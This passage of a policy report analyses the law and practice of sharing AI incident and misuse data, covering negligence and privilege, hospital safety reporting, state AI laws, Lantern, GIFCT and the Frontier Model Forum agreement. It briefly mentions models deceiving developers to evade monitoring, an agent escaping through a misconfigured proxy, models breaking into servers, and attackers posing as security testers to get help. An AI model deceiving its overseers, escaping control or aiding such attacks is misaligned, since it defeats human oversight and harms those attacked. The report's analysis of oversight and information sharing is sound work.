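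The report's date also matters because a plaintiff in a negligence case generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable. A report written a month before the harm shows that the developer knew of the danger, and if the developer did little about it, a jury may add punitive damages. So that companies aren't afraid to fix things, US evidence law stops plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, but many courts don't extend this rule to the investigation that led to the repair.

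A company that shares a report can also lose lawyer-client privilege, which usually protects legal advice only while the client keeps it from outsiders. If the engineers' report repeats the legal department's view of who was at fault, the patient's lawyers may get to read that view too.

Finally, a shared report can contradict what the company has told the public. If a developer tells investors that its controls work well but tells rivals how they failed, shareholders can use the report to challenge what they were told. From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also exposes large developers to penalties for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

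### Capital One's failed claim

Companies often try to protect an investigation by having their lawyers direct it. US courts protect "work product", meaning documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Capital One relied on this doctrine after a 2019 breach that exposed the data of 106 million applicants. The bank already had a contract with the cybersecurity firm Mandiant to respond to such incidents. After the breach it hired a law firm, and Mandiant wrote its report under the lawyers' direction.

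The plaintiffs demanded the report, and in May 2020 a magistrate judge ordered Capital One to hand it over. According to Sidley's *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, the judge found that Mandiant would have prepared the report whether or not anyone sued. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* explains that the test required Capital One to show that the report would not have existed in substantially the same form without the litigation.

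Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) notes that the bank had also sent the report to many employees outside its legal department, to external auditors and to regulators. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* explains that, in the judge's view, sharing the report did "not necessarily constitute a waiver" of protection. However, the wide distribution hurt the bank's case because it showed that the bank had wanted the report mainly for business and regulatory reasons. A district judge upheld the order that June, according to National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute*.

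An AI developer would have an even weaker claim to legal protection for a report written to help rivals fix their models, because its purpose is unrelated to litigation from the start. Having a lawyer send it would change little. The developer could also risk losing protection for its legal analysis by including it in the same document. It would be safer to write a short technical account for other developers and keep the lawyers' assessment in a separate document that never leaves the company. Plaintiffs could probably still get the technical account, so it should stick to what the engineers know and leave out speculation about blame.

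### People outside the contract

A sharing agreement can require every recipient to keep a report confidential, but it can't bind an injured plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. A court can order a company to produce a document it has promised to keep secret, and plaintiffs can request the report from any company that has a copy.

If a patient sues both the developer that sent a warning and the one that ignored it, a promise between the developers not to sue each other doesn't limit the claim. Only a legislature or a court can make the report privileged, and the 2015 cyber Act did not do so for reports shared between companies.

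### The privilege for hospitals

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, published *To Err Is Human*, which called for a national system for reporting medical errors and learning from them. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), a review by the US health department's inspector general, explains how the resulting system works.

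A hospital can choose to sign a contract with a patient safety organisation, which collects and analyses error reports from its members. The organisation may be a company, a non-profit or part of a health system, but it must be on a federal list kept by the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). To be listed, it must certify that it has qualified staff and procedures to keep reports confidential. It must also have at least two genuine contracts with healthcare providers in every two-year period and renew its certification every three years. Health insurers, regulators and accreditation bodies can't be listed, so hospitals don't have to report their errors to an organisation that could punish them.

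The Act protects "patient safety work product", which includes material that a hospital prepares for the organisation and sends to it, as well as the organisation's own analysis. With limited exceptions, nobody can obtain it through a subpoena, discovery or a freedom of information request.

For example, a nurse might give a patient ten times the intended dose because two vials look alike. The patient's chart records the drug, the dose and the time. The hospital's safety team interviews the staff, writes an analysis of how the pharmacy stores the vials and sends it to the patient safety organisation, which warns other hospitals. If the patient sues, their lawyers can get the chart and question the nurse under oath, but can't get the analysis.

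The contract lets the hospital join this system, but the protection comes from the Act. AI developers who copied the contract word for word would get the confidentiality promises without the privilege.

### Disputes over what the privilege covers

Courts have disagreed about which documents the Act protects. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court held that a pharmacy's incident reports were privileged. Two years later Kentucky's highest court refused to protect reports that a hospital had created to comply with state law, and Florida's highest court reached a similar conclusion in 2017. The US Supreme Court declined to review either decision.

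In 2016, Kentucky's court clarified that documents a hospital produces solely for its patient safety organisation are privileged, but that a hospital can't avoid a mandatory report by storing the information in its patient safety system. The health department issued guidance that year that also excluded information prepared for other purposes from the privilege. A hospital that uses one form for both its state regulator and its patient safety organisation may therefore lose the privilege. As in the Capital One case, whether a document is privileged depends on why someone wrote it.

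This uncertainty has discouraged some hospitals from taking part. In HHS OIG's survey, 57 per cent of hospitals that worked with a patient safety organisation found it challenging to tell which information the Act protected. Nearly three-quarters of hospitals that didn't work with one said uncertainty about legal protection was a factor in that choice. One organisation said that some Florida hospitals did not report patient safety information because of this uncertainty.

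HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that 20 years after Congress created the privilege, some hospitals still did not trust it to keep their reports out of lawsuits. State inspectors working for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, had sometimes asked hospitals for the protected material.

### Many members, few national reports

Even so, by 2018, 59 per cent of the general acute-care hospitals in Medicare worked with a patient safety organisation. Of these, 83 per cent called the legal protections very important to their decision to join, and 80 per cent said the organisation's feedback had helped prevent future errors. In one case, an organisation's warning to members about a malfunctioning medical device helped a hospital find and fix its own. However, the 83 and 80 per cent figures reflect hospitals' opinions, and the inspector general found little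 research on whether the programme had made patients safer nationwide.

Patient safety organisations hold confidential meetings called safe tables, where staff from different hospitals discuss errors. One organisation said its membership had quadrupled since it began holding them, and that providers who hesitated to submit written reports would talk there. AI developers could hold similar meetings, but without a legal privilege covering the discussions, a plaintiff's lawyer could later question the people who attended.

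Much less information reached the national database that the Act also required. AHRQ accepts data only in its Common Formats, a set of standard definitions and forms. In 2018, 31 of the 74 patient safety organisations that answered the survey could not contribute because they neither used these formats nor converted their data to them.

The forms did not suit every kind of error. Forty organisations said the forms captured too little information, and 31 said they captured too much. One hospital classified up to half of its events as "other", and one organisation said the share could reach 80 per cent, which made the data hard to analyse. A single form for AI incidents could have the same problem, since an engineer investigating a jailbreak needs different details from one investigating an escaped agent.

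Adopting the Common Formats didn't guarantee that data from different organisations would be comparable. About half of the organisations that worked with hospitals were using some version of the forms by 2023. The inspector general interviewed five organisations. Four had modified the forms and one did not use them.

In 2022, only 3 of the 44 patient safety organisations that worked with hospitals sent data to the national database. The database received 200,110 reports, while one organisation told the inspector general that it collected 500,000 a year. Organisations saw little benefit in paying to convert their data, because the national analysis was often too general to help a hospital prevent errors. Hospitals also feared that the health department would use the reports to punish them, although a contractor removes identifying details before AHRQ sees the data.

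The privilege covered both kinds of sharing, so it can't explain the difference by itself. A hospital that reported to its patient safety organisation could get advice, comparisons with similar hospitals and a chance to talk to their staff. It got very little from reporting to the national database. AI developers are therefore more likely to keep using an exchange that helps them investigate their own incidents than one that only collects reports.

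The programme also depends on hospitals noticing and recording their errors. The inspector general found that about a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in 2018, and that hospitals had failed to record about half of these events. The share of patients harmed was almost the same as ten years earlier, but this doesn't prove that the programme failed, since most participating hospitals had joined within the previous five years and many other things affect patient safety.

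AHRQ accepted all four of the inspector general's 2025 recommendations. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* lists two as completed in March 2026, including one to explain how the national database protects and uses reports. The recommendation on standard definitions of patient harm remains open.

### What victims can still find out

Patient advocates told the inspector general that some hospitals may be using the privilege to avoid accountability. A hospital could report an error to its patient safety organisation just to keep the patient's family from seeing the report. The inspector general did not establish how often this happens, but said doing so would go against the law's purpose.

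Supporters of the privilege can reply that the underlying facts stay open to discovery. The Act doesn't protect medical records, billing records or other original documents, and a hospital can't hide a fact by copying it into a protected report. The family loses only the analysis, which the hospital might never have written without the privilege.

This reply is convincing when fear of a lawsuit would have stopped the hospital from investigating, but weaker when the hospital would have investigated anyway, because the family then loses evidence and nobody learns anything more. The facts may also be hard to interpret without the analysis. The patient's chart may show that a nurse gave the wrong dose, but not that the hospital already knew the vials were easy to confuse.

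People harmed by AI systems would lose more from a privilege than patients do, because they have no equivalent of a medical chart. The developer holds the logs and may delete them before anyone sues, and the victim may not know which company's model was involved. A law that made AI incident analysis privileged should also require developers to preserve the logs and give injured people access to the relevant parts.

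### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. The two state laws apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both use the term "critical safety incident", which the New York law defines as any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
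- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth category doesn't require harm, but it excludes deception that occurs during a test designed to provoke deception.

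The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, has summarised the code's deadlines. Counsel Stack reproduces California's reporting rules, and the law firm Wiley compares them with New York's in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

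| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | No separate rule |
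| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Every 4 weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

The state laws set a high threshold for reporting. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, but a California official said at a hearing that this "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI thought it far from clear whether the break-in triggered the laws in California and New York or a similar one in Illinois.

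Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, asked the state to strengthen it after the attack. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, also concludes that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Developers may therefore have to report more.

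### How confidential the mandatory reports are

California accepts reports through a confidential channel, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. They will publish yearly summaries without company names, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

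Governments can still use the reports under these rules. California may share them with its legislature, its governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security. New York's office must consider sending them to the state attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Neither state offers the protection from punishment that the FAA offers airline employees who report.

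The public-records exemptions also apply only to the government's copy. A plaintiff can still request the developer's copy in discovery. New York's law doesn't let victims sue over violations of the law itself, but it preserves their rights under other laws, including the right to sue for negligence.

### When sharing could start a deadline

The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that voluntary sharing could trigger mandatory reporting. That concern is justified for only some kinds of information. Companies can share most red-team findings without triggering the state laws, because a weakness is not an incident and the deception category excludes tests designed to provoke deception. Most near misses also fall outside these laws because nobody was hurt. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer during ordinary use, which the laws do cover.

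Suppose company A discovers such a case and describes it to other developers on 1 March, then reports it to New York on 10 March. The 1 March message is evidence that A knew enough that day to start the 72-hour reporting period, although sharing the case didn't create the duty to report it. A no-admission clause in the sharing agreement wouldn't change the date. The company's lawyers should therefore check whether an incident is reportable before engineers share it, which will slow some warnings.

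A developer that receives the warning doesn't have to report A's incident, because both state laws cover only incidents that involve a developer's own models. But if company B reads the warning, searches its logs and finds a serious enough case of its own model doing the same thing, it then has 72 hours to report the case in New York and 15 days in California. B would have the same duty if it had found the case without the warning. A cautious lawyer might still prefer that B not search its logs, but finding such cases is a good reason to share warnings.

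The EU code goes further by requiring developers to monitor outside sources, including research papers and incident databases, for serious incidents. Authorities could reasonably expect a developer to also check the warnings it receives through an exchange.

Legislators could reduce the conflict by stating that a developer doesn't have to report an incident just because it received a warning about someone else's model. They could also give voluntary reports a privilege like the one for hospitals. But if courts followed the Kentucky and Florida rulings and protected only documents that developers wrote voluntarily, every new reporting requirement could shrink the privilege, unless the law clearly separated the required facts from the voluntary analysis.

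The deadlines may make this separation easier. The Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they are based on the assumption that a company has already found the root cause. A developer could give New York the basic facts within 72 hours, then investigate the cause and write a separate analysis for other developers. Under a hospital-style law, the analysis would have a better claim to protection than the initial report.

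## Sharing data on abusive users: the Lantern programme

An incident report can hurt the company that writes it, but misuse data can hurt the user it describes, who has not signed the contract and may never learn that companies are exchanging the data. Since 2023, technology companies have shared such data through Lantern, a programme against online child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, runs the programme. Its *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* reports 35 participants, including OpenAI, so at least one leading AI developer has already signed a common contract for exchanging misuse data.

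### How a company joins

Abusers often move between services. An adult may meet a child in a game, then ask them to move to a private messaging app and demand pictures there. The game company sees only the first approach, and the messaging company sees only what follows.

A company that wants to join Lantern applies to the coalition. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2023*, it must have:

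- enough qualified staff to review information by hand
- published rules against child sexual exploitation
- a public privacy policy that explains when it may share users' information for safety
- a way to report illegal material to the authorities
- an appeals process that answers users within a normal time for the industry.

Existing participants also see a company's application before the coalition approves it. The company then signs a single agreement with all the other participants. The coalition oversees compliance and can expel a company that breaks the terms. Participants must disclose any government attempt to access the database within 14 days.

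The checks continue after a company joins. Each year its staff take training, and the company completes a compliance survey and an assessment of how it protects the data. One of the 26 companies enrolled in 2024 could not meet the requirements and had to leave, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* (2025).

### What companies send

Companies in Lantern share pieces of information called signals. A signal may be a web address, a keyword, a prompt for an image generator, an account detail such as a username or email address, or a hash. A hash is a digital fingerprint that lets a company recognise a copy of a known image or video without receiving the file itself.

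The sender attaches at least one label from a common list, such as grooming or sextortion (threatening to publish sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more). It also states how severe the violation is and whether it has reviewed the case. The law and the sender's privacy policy must permit the sharing, and the signal must be necessary and proportionate. Participants may not share passport numbers, employment records or sensitive personal characteristics.

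Some participants see less than others. Banks and payment companies use a separate database, which contains only cases with a confirmed financial link, and they can't send signals back. Technology companies can also send a signal to chosen partners instead of everyone. AI developers could likewise send a new attack prompt to all members but a user's email address only to a company the user has probably tried.

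Lantern at first barred companies from sharing information about child users, apart from hashes of abuse images. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a new procedure that lets them share signals about minors who abuse other children. The sender must check that sharing is necessary, mark the signal as sensitive and send it only to the company directly concerned.

### Why the recipient must investigate

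The Tech Coalition says that signals "are not decisions or conclusions". A company that receives one has to find a violation of its own rules on its own service before it acts. A signal may be misleading because the same username belongs to different people on two services, a criminal has taken over someone else's account, or the sender has made a mistake.

In one case, Meta shared signals about a man who was distributing abuse material and seemed to be arranging payments. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used these signals to find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases. It closed the accounts and reported them to the authorities. Block would have struggled to recognise the payments as suspicious without Meta's information, and Meta could not see the payments.

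A trial between two companies shows why investigation matters. One sent the other usernames that offenders had advertised as contacts for more abuse material. The second company investigated and acted on 73.5 per cent of them. If it had banned every username automatically, it would have had no grounds of its own for about a quarter of the bans. The coalition did not explain what happened to that quarter. Some may have belonged to innocent people, and others to offenders whose accounts held no evidence.

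### What the figures show

The coalition's three yearly reports give these totals:

| Year | Companies at year end | Signals shared | Accounts acted on | Items of content acted on | Web addresses removed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and 2023 | 12 | 768,044 | 30,989 | 1,293 | 389 |
| 2024 | 26 | 296,336 | 102,082 | 7,048 | 135,077 |
| 2025 | 31 | 983,602 | 31,504 | 17,778 | 27,646 |

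The actions are in addition to whatever the sender had already done on its own service. They range from warnings to permanent bans.

The number of signals more than tripled in 2025, while the number of accounts acted on fell by 69 per cent. Companies changed how they tracked results, and 26 reported them for 2025 compared with 10 for 2024, so these figures don't prove that Lantern became less useful. But they show that the number of signals is a poor measure of success, as it was for the government's cyber exchange.

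Companies shared 52,761 account details in 2024 but only 6,941 in 2025, when web addresses and hashes made up almost all of the signals shared. Account details are the closest equivalent to what AI developers would share about banned users. The Tech Coalition wants to reverse the decline by encouraging companies to send several details about each offender, which would make a match more likely.

Lantern has had less trouble with free-riding than the cyber exchange, where very few participants sent anything. In 2025, 15 of Lantern's 31 companies shared signals. This is partly because the coalition selects companies that are able to take part. Reporting an abusive user also embarrasses a company less than reporting its own failure. And US law already requires online services to report child abuse material they find, so companies have often done much of the work needed to share a signal. AI developers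 might therefore share misuse data more readily than incident data.

### How one error reaches several companies

Before the launch, the coalition commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) concluded that Lantern could fill a serious gap in child protection, but that sharing could make one company's mistakes worse. A signal loses context when it leaves the service where it began. If several companies act on a false signal, the user may lose several accounts at once and have to appeal to each company separately.

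Suppose a false signal names someone with accounts at *k* other companies, and each company has a probability *q* of wrongly confirming it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one more company punishes the user is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

With five other accounts and a 10 per cent chance of error at each, the chance of at least one error is 41 per cent if the companies decide independently. Their decisions are probably not fully independent, because a reviewer who sees the label "grooming" may read an ambiguous message less charitably. This makes several companies more likely to repeat the same mistake.

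BSR also warned that companies might punish users without notice for conduct on another service. It thought some groups faced a higher risk of false accusation, including gay and transgender people, whose discussions of sexuality others have labelled as grooming. It added that some participants might skip the required review because they lacked staff.

Human reviewers also miss some errors. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a former London teacher whom Instagram banned under its child exploitation rules. The BBC understood that a human moderator checked the case and upheld the ban, but Instagram later apologised and restored the account. Other users said Instagram never told them which post had broken the rules. The article does not connect these bans to Lantern, but a company that wrongly bans someone could also pass the error on to other companies through the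 programme.

An error in a shared list can affect people with no connection to the original case. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) describes an example from 2008, when the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, put the cover of a rock album on its list of child abuse images. Internet providers that used the list blocked the band's Wikipedia page and accidentally stopped most British users from editing any page on the site.

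Only the company that sent a Lantern signal can correct it. Other participants can give feedback but can't remove the signal. Companies must offer appeals and withdraw signals that no longer apply, but the coalition's reports don't give the number of users who won an appeal, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate. An exchange between AI developers should record which companies acted on each signal, so that a correction reaches all of them.

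A shared mistake could be especially harmful in AI because there are few leading developers. A novelist who asks how a poison works, or a security researcher who writes test malware, could lose access to most of the best models. These cases are also harder to judge than a known abuse image, since the same prompt can be harmless or criminal depending on who sends it.

Refusing to share data also carries risks. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) reports that a participant in its discussion of these systems thought abandoning them would probably create greater human rights risks than using them. According to the same discussion, moving from hashes to usernames creates greater privacy risks and more mistaken identifications.

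### The counter-terrorism hash database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) avoids some of these problems by sharing hashes without any user data. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube created its database in December 2016. By the end of 2025 it held about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). GIFCT had 39 members, including Anthropic, which joined that year. Members must sign an information-sharing agreement before using the database, and each decides what to do about a match.

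Members had given feedback on only about 2 per cent of one another's hashes, though most of that feedback agreed with the original label. GIFCT reported the findings of its first sample check in December 2022, six years after the database began.

The database also originally covered only material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, and later added attackers' videos and manifestos. It now uses labels for types of behaviour as well, and about three-quarters of the hashes with such labels concern the glorification of terrorism, which is much harder to define than membership of a listed group. The digital rights group EFF warned that if YouTube wrongly labelled a video of Syrian atrocities as terrorist content and shared its hash, evidence of human rights violations could disappear from many services.

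GIFCT is preparing to share other kinds of information. Gilmour (2026) explains in *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts* that GIFCT's new standard non-disclosure agreement lays the groundwork. AI developers should expect similar pressure to widen an exchange, and could require a member vote before adding any new category of misuse.

### US privacy law

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the rules depend on the type of record. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 applies to companies that carry or store communications for the public. It generally forbids them from disclosing the contents of messages but lets them give other companies account details and network addresses. The companies covered by the Act need a legal exception or formal process to give those details to the government.

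It is unclear how far the Act covers conversations with an AI model, partly because the developer might count as the recipient of the user's message. If it applies, a developer could share a banned user's email address with a rival more easily than the user's prompts. The Act has exceptions, including when the user consents or when the company is protecting its own rights or property. For hacking, the 2015 cyber Act also lets companies share threat indicators despite other laws, as long as it remains in force.

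Developers must also follow their own privacy policies, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a violation as deception. BSR found that some companies' lawyers advised against using Lantern because sharing users' data might conflict with existing policies. An AI developer might therefore have to change its privacy policy before signing an agreement.

California's privacy law defines selling personal information as disclosing it for money "or other valuable consideration". If an exchange required members to supply user records in return for other members' records, a court might call that a sale, which users have a right to refuse. Developers could reduce this risk by letting members meet any contribution requirement with red-team findings instead of user records.

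### EU privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who can be identified, including their account details and prompts. In 2016 the EU's highest court ruled that an IP address can also be personal data if the company holding it has a legal way to find out who used it. Hashing an email address doesn't exempt it from the GDPR, because a recipient that already has the address can compute the same hash and recognise the user.

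A developer would probably justify sharing by its "legitimate interests". It would have to show that the interest was genuine, that sharing was necessary and that the user's rights did not outweigh that interest. Under the regulation, preventing fraud and protecting networks can count as legitimate interests. A short extract showing an attack would be easier to defend than a whole conversation, especially since people tell chatbots about their health, politics and sex lives, and the regulation gives such data special protection.

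The GDPR allows companies to process data about criminal offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. If this rule covers a developer's suspicion that a user has committed a crime, a legitimate interest is not enough to justify sharing it, and whether sharing is lawful may differ between countries.

The recipient must normally tell the user within a month that it has their data, unless doing so would seriously undermine the purpose of sharing it, for example by alerting a criminal. It also generally can't fully automate a decision that seriously affects someone. Requiring human review, as Lantern does, would help AI developers comply with this rule.

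Companies that send data from the EU to a country without approved privacy protections often use a standard contract that the European Commission published in 2021. They can't change its core text. An optional clause lets a new company join later if the existing parties agree. AI developers could attach this contract to their own agreement instead of negotiating new transfer terms.

### What developers publish about banned users

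AI developers already publish some information about users they ban. In August 2024 OpenAI described an Iranian influence operation that had used ChatGPT to write about the US presidential election. OpenAI showed examples of the group's articles and social media comments, but did not publish the email addresses used for the ChatGPT accounts. In June 2025 it described a Russian-speaking malware author who signed up with temporary email addresses and used each account for a single conversation. Other developers could search for that pattern, but could not check whether the same addresses appeared in their own records.

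Anthropic made a similar choice in November 2025 when it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It explained that the attackers had posed as security testers to get the model's help, but did not publish their account details, network addresses or full prompts.

An email address may belong to someone whose account a criminal stole, thousands of people may share one network address through the same privacy service, and others may copy an attack from a full prompt. These are good reasons to keep such details private, but another developer may need them to find the same user, whether that user is running a fraud or attempting distillation.

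## The Frontier Model Forum agreement and direct exchanges between developers

Under a private agreement, developers can send each other details they leave out of public reports. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed such an agreement in March 2025. The Forum has not published the text, but its documents describe the main terms. Some members have also dealt with each other directly. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it was holding safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

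### A year of drafting

When the Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023, its mandate included setting up trusted ways to share information about AI risks. It took 20 months to reach a signed agreement. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members' experts and lawyers spent a year working with the Forum to define what companies could share and establish "necessary legal protections".

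The six companies took a long time to negotiate one agreement, and negotiating 15 separate contracts, one for each pair, might have taken less work. But another company could now sign the same text without a new negotiation.

While the lawyers worked, the Forum tried briefings on material that its members had already published. Anthropic had released several jailbreaks and OpenAI had released reports on malicious users, so the Forum notified researchers at the other companies. A cautious lawyer could approve this without a contract because the information was public. Sharing it also did the companies almost no commercial harm, so the briefings don't show whether legal or commercial concerns were holding back other sharing.

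Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, called the contract a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), written testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. The phrase suggests that members choose what to send and that the contract is separate from Forum membership. If so, an outside company might be able to sign it without joining.

### What members may share

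The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who the attackers are and how they work
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological or nuclear weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

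The Forum limits all three to serious risks to national security and public safety. A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen clearly qualifies. A criminal's use of a chatbot to write romance scams probably doesn't, because the criminal is not attacking the model and the harm is not on that scale. The agreement therefore covers much less misuse data than AI developers hold.

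Capabilities of concern are probably the most commercially sensitive category, because a developer that tells its rivals an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks also reveals how advanced the model is.

None of the categories mentions incidents or near misses. If an agent escaped through a badly configured network proxy, the developer could probably share what the escape revealed about the agent's autonomy. It is less clear that the agreement covers the mistake in the proxy, which is ordinary software, or a near miss of the same kind. This gap is odd because the Forum itself argued in a May 2026 issue brief that voluntary channels are the best place for near misses.

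The Forum says the narrow scope brings together the teams that build the fixes and gives them the information they need. Meserole told Congress that channels for AI risks should focus on useful signals instead of volume. Experience with the government's automated cyber exchange supports this view. But a narrow scope can still include some incidents. The Forum could add a category for serious escapes and still keep out most low-value reports.

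### Nine permitted uses

The May 2026 brief also lists what a recipient may do with the information:

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection | Improve its detection systems and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development | Train models to close known safety gaps, including with synthetic data |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for specific threats |
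| Model evaluations | Design safety tests and red-teaming exercises |
| Safeguards | Strengthen its defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Do research that supports responsible development and independent evaluation |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring | Detect unusual behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

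Most of the entries also limit use to safety or security purposes, a restriction that the Traffic Light Protocol labels used in cybersecurity don't include.

Suppose company A sends company B 500 prompts that get past A's filter for biological questions. B may run the prompts on its own model, train the model to refuse them and build a tool that detects similar ones. B may not use them to reverse-engineer A's filter and sell a copy, or show them to customers as proof that A's model is unsafe. If B did either, A could claim a breach of contract. These limits also help A protect the prompts as trade secrets.

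The same limits help with antitrust because none of the nine uses involves prices, output or release dates. The uses also cover only each recipient's own models, systems and policies, and B alone decides whether to retrain its model and when to release it. If someone later sued, the companies could cite the list as evidence of the exchange's purpose, though a court would also look at what they did.

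However, the boundary between safety and ordinary product work is hard to enforce. Customers pay for a model that resists manipulation, so fixing a safety gap can also make the product more attractive. Synthetic data written to close the gap might improve the model in other ways. And an engineer who reads about a rival's dangerous new capability can't forget how far ahead the rival is. A company could reduce this problem by sending reports only to a safety team that has no role in planning products. The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems to protect intellectual property, but it doesn't say whether they separate staff in this way.

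### The first year

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols in the first year. The May brief adds that this led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but doesn't describe any of them.

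The Forum also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a request to find flaws in a program might come from the engineer who maintains it or from someone who wants to break into it. The resources include documents on how models should respond and datasets for testing the models. Joint work is useful here because a user refused by one model can ask another. The Forum plans to use the same channel to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

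Outsiders can't check how well the agreement works. The Forum's accounts don't include the number of reports, how soon after a discovery members sent them, or how often a company's lawyers blocked one. Nor do they mention any penalty for misusing or leaking a report. The Future of Life Institute concluded in 2025 that it was unclear how members implemented and used the agreement, and the two later documents add few of these details. The statement that "the member firms" had shared information could be true even if one company had sent nearly all of it.

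The Forum has a fair reason not to publish a simple count of reports, since large counts meant little in the cyber exchange and in Lantern. But it could publish how many members contributed, the typical delay between finding a weakness and sharing it, and how many fixes resulted, none of which would help an attacker. The members fund the Forum, so these figures would make its favourable account of their work more convincing.

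The first year suggests that the contract helped. Companies that had been briefing each other on published material were exchanging collections of jailbreaks within a year of signing. But developers give up relatively little by sharing jailbreaks, because every developer's models can be jailbroken and a rival learns little from the fact that a jailbreak exists. The Forum doesn't report that any member described an escaped agent or a safeguard that failed in use. Members may have withheld such cases for commercial reasons, or the agreement's categories may have left them out.

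### Developers outside the Forum

Several important developers are not members of the Forum. Just Security noted in August 2026 that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was outside it, as were all startups and smaller companies. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found no public evidence that the company, then called xAI, systematically shared incident data or model failures with others in the industry. No Chinese developer is a member, and the members regard some Chinese developers as adversaries.

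If a jailbreak works on most models but only six companies hear about it, an attacker can still use it on a seventh company's model. Companies that are not told also have to find each weakness themselves, and the smaller ones have fewer people to do it.

The Forum said in February 2026 that it would pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models. In May it still described expansion as something it was working towards. Keeping the contract secret can't help, because an outside company's lawyers can't read it before the company decides whether to ask for admission. They can read ISDA's master agreement before the company decides to trade derivatives. Publishing the Forum's agreement would reveal no attacks, and it would save the most time for startups without large legal departments.

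There are also good reasons to admit newcomers slowly. Each new member is another place from which a working attack could leak, and a small developer might receive many reports but have few to send. The Forum could first warn newcomers about weaknesses in their own models, then give them access to the wider collection of reports once they had shown they could protect it.

### Sharing information about distillation

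Distillation has been an unusual test of the agreement because members have a commercial interest in sharing information about a practice that lets rivals benefit from their research without paying for it. Companies often distil their own models legitimately, but Meserole's testimony concerned "adversarial distillation", in which someone copies another company's model on a large scale and against its terms of service. The copy gains the original's abilities but not its safeguards, and anyone can use it if its maker releases it openly.

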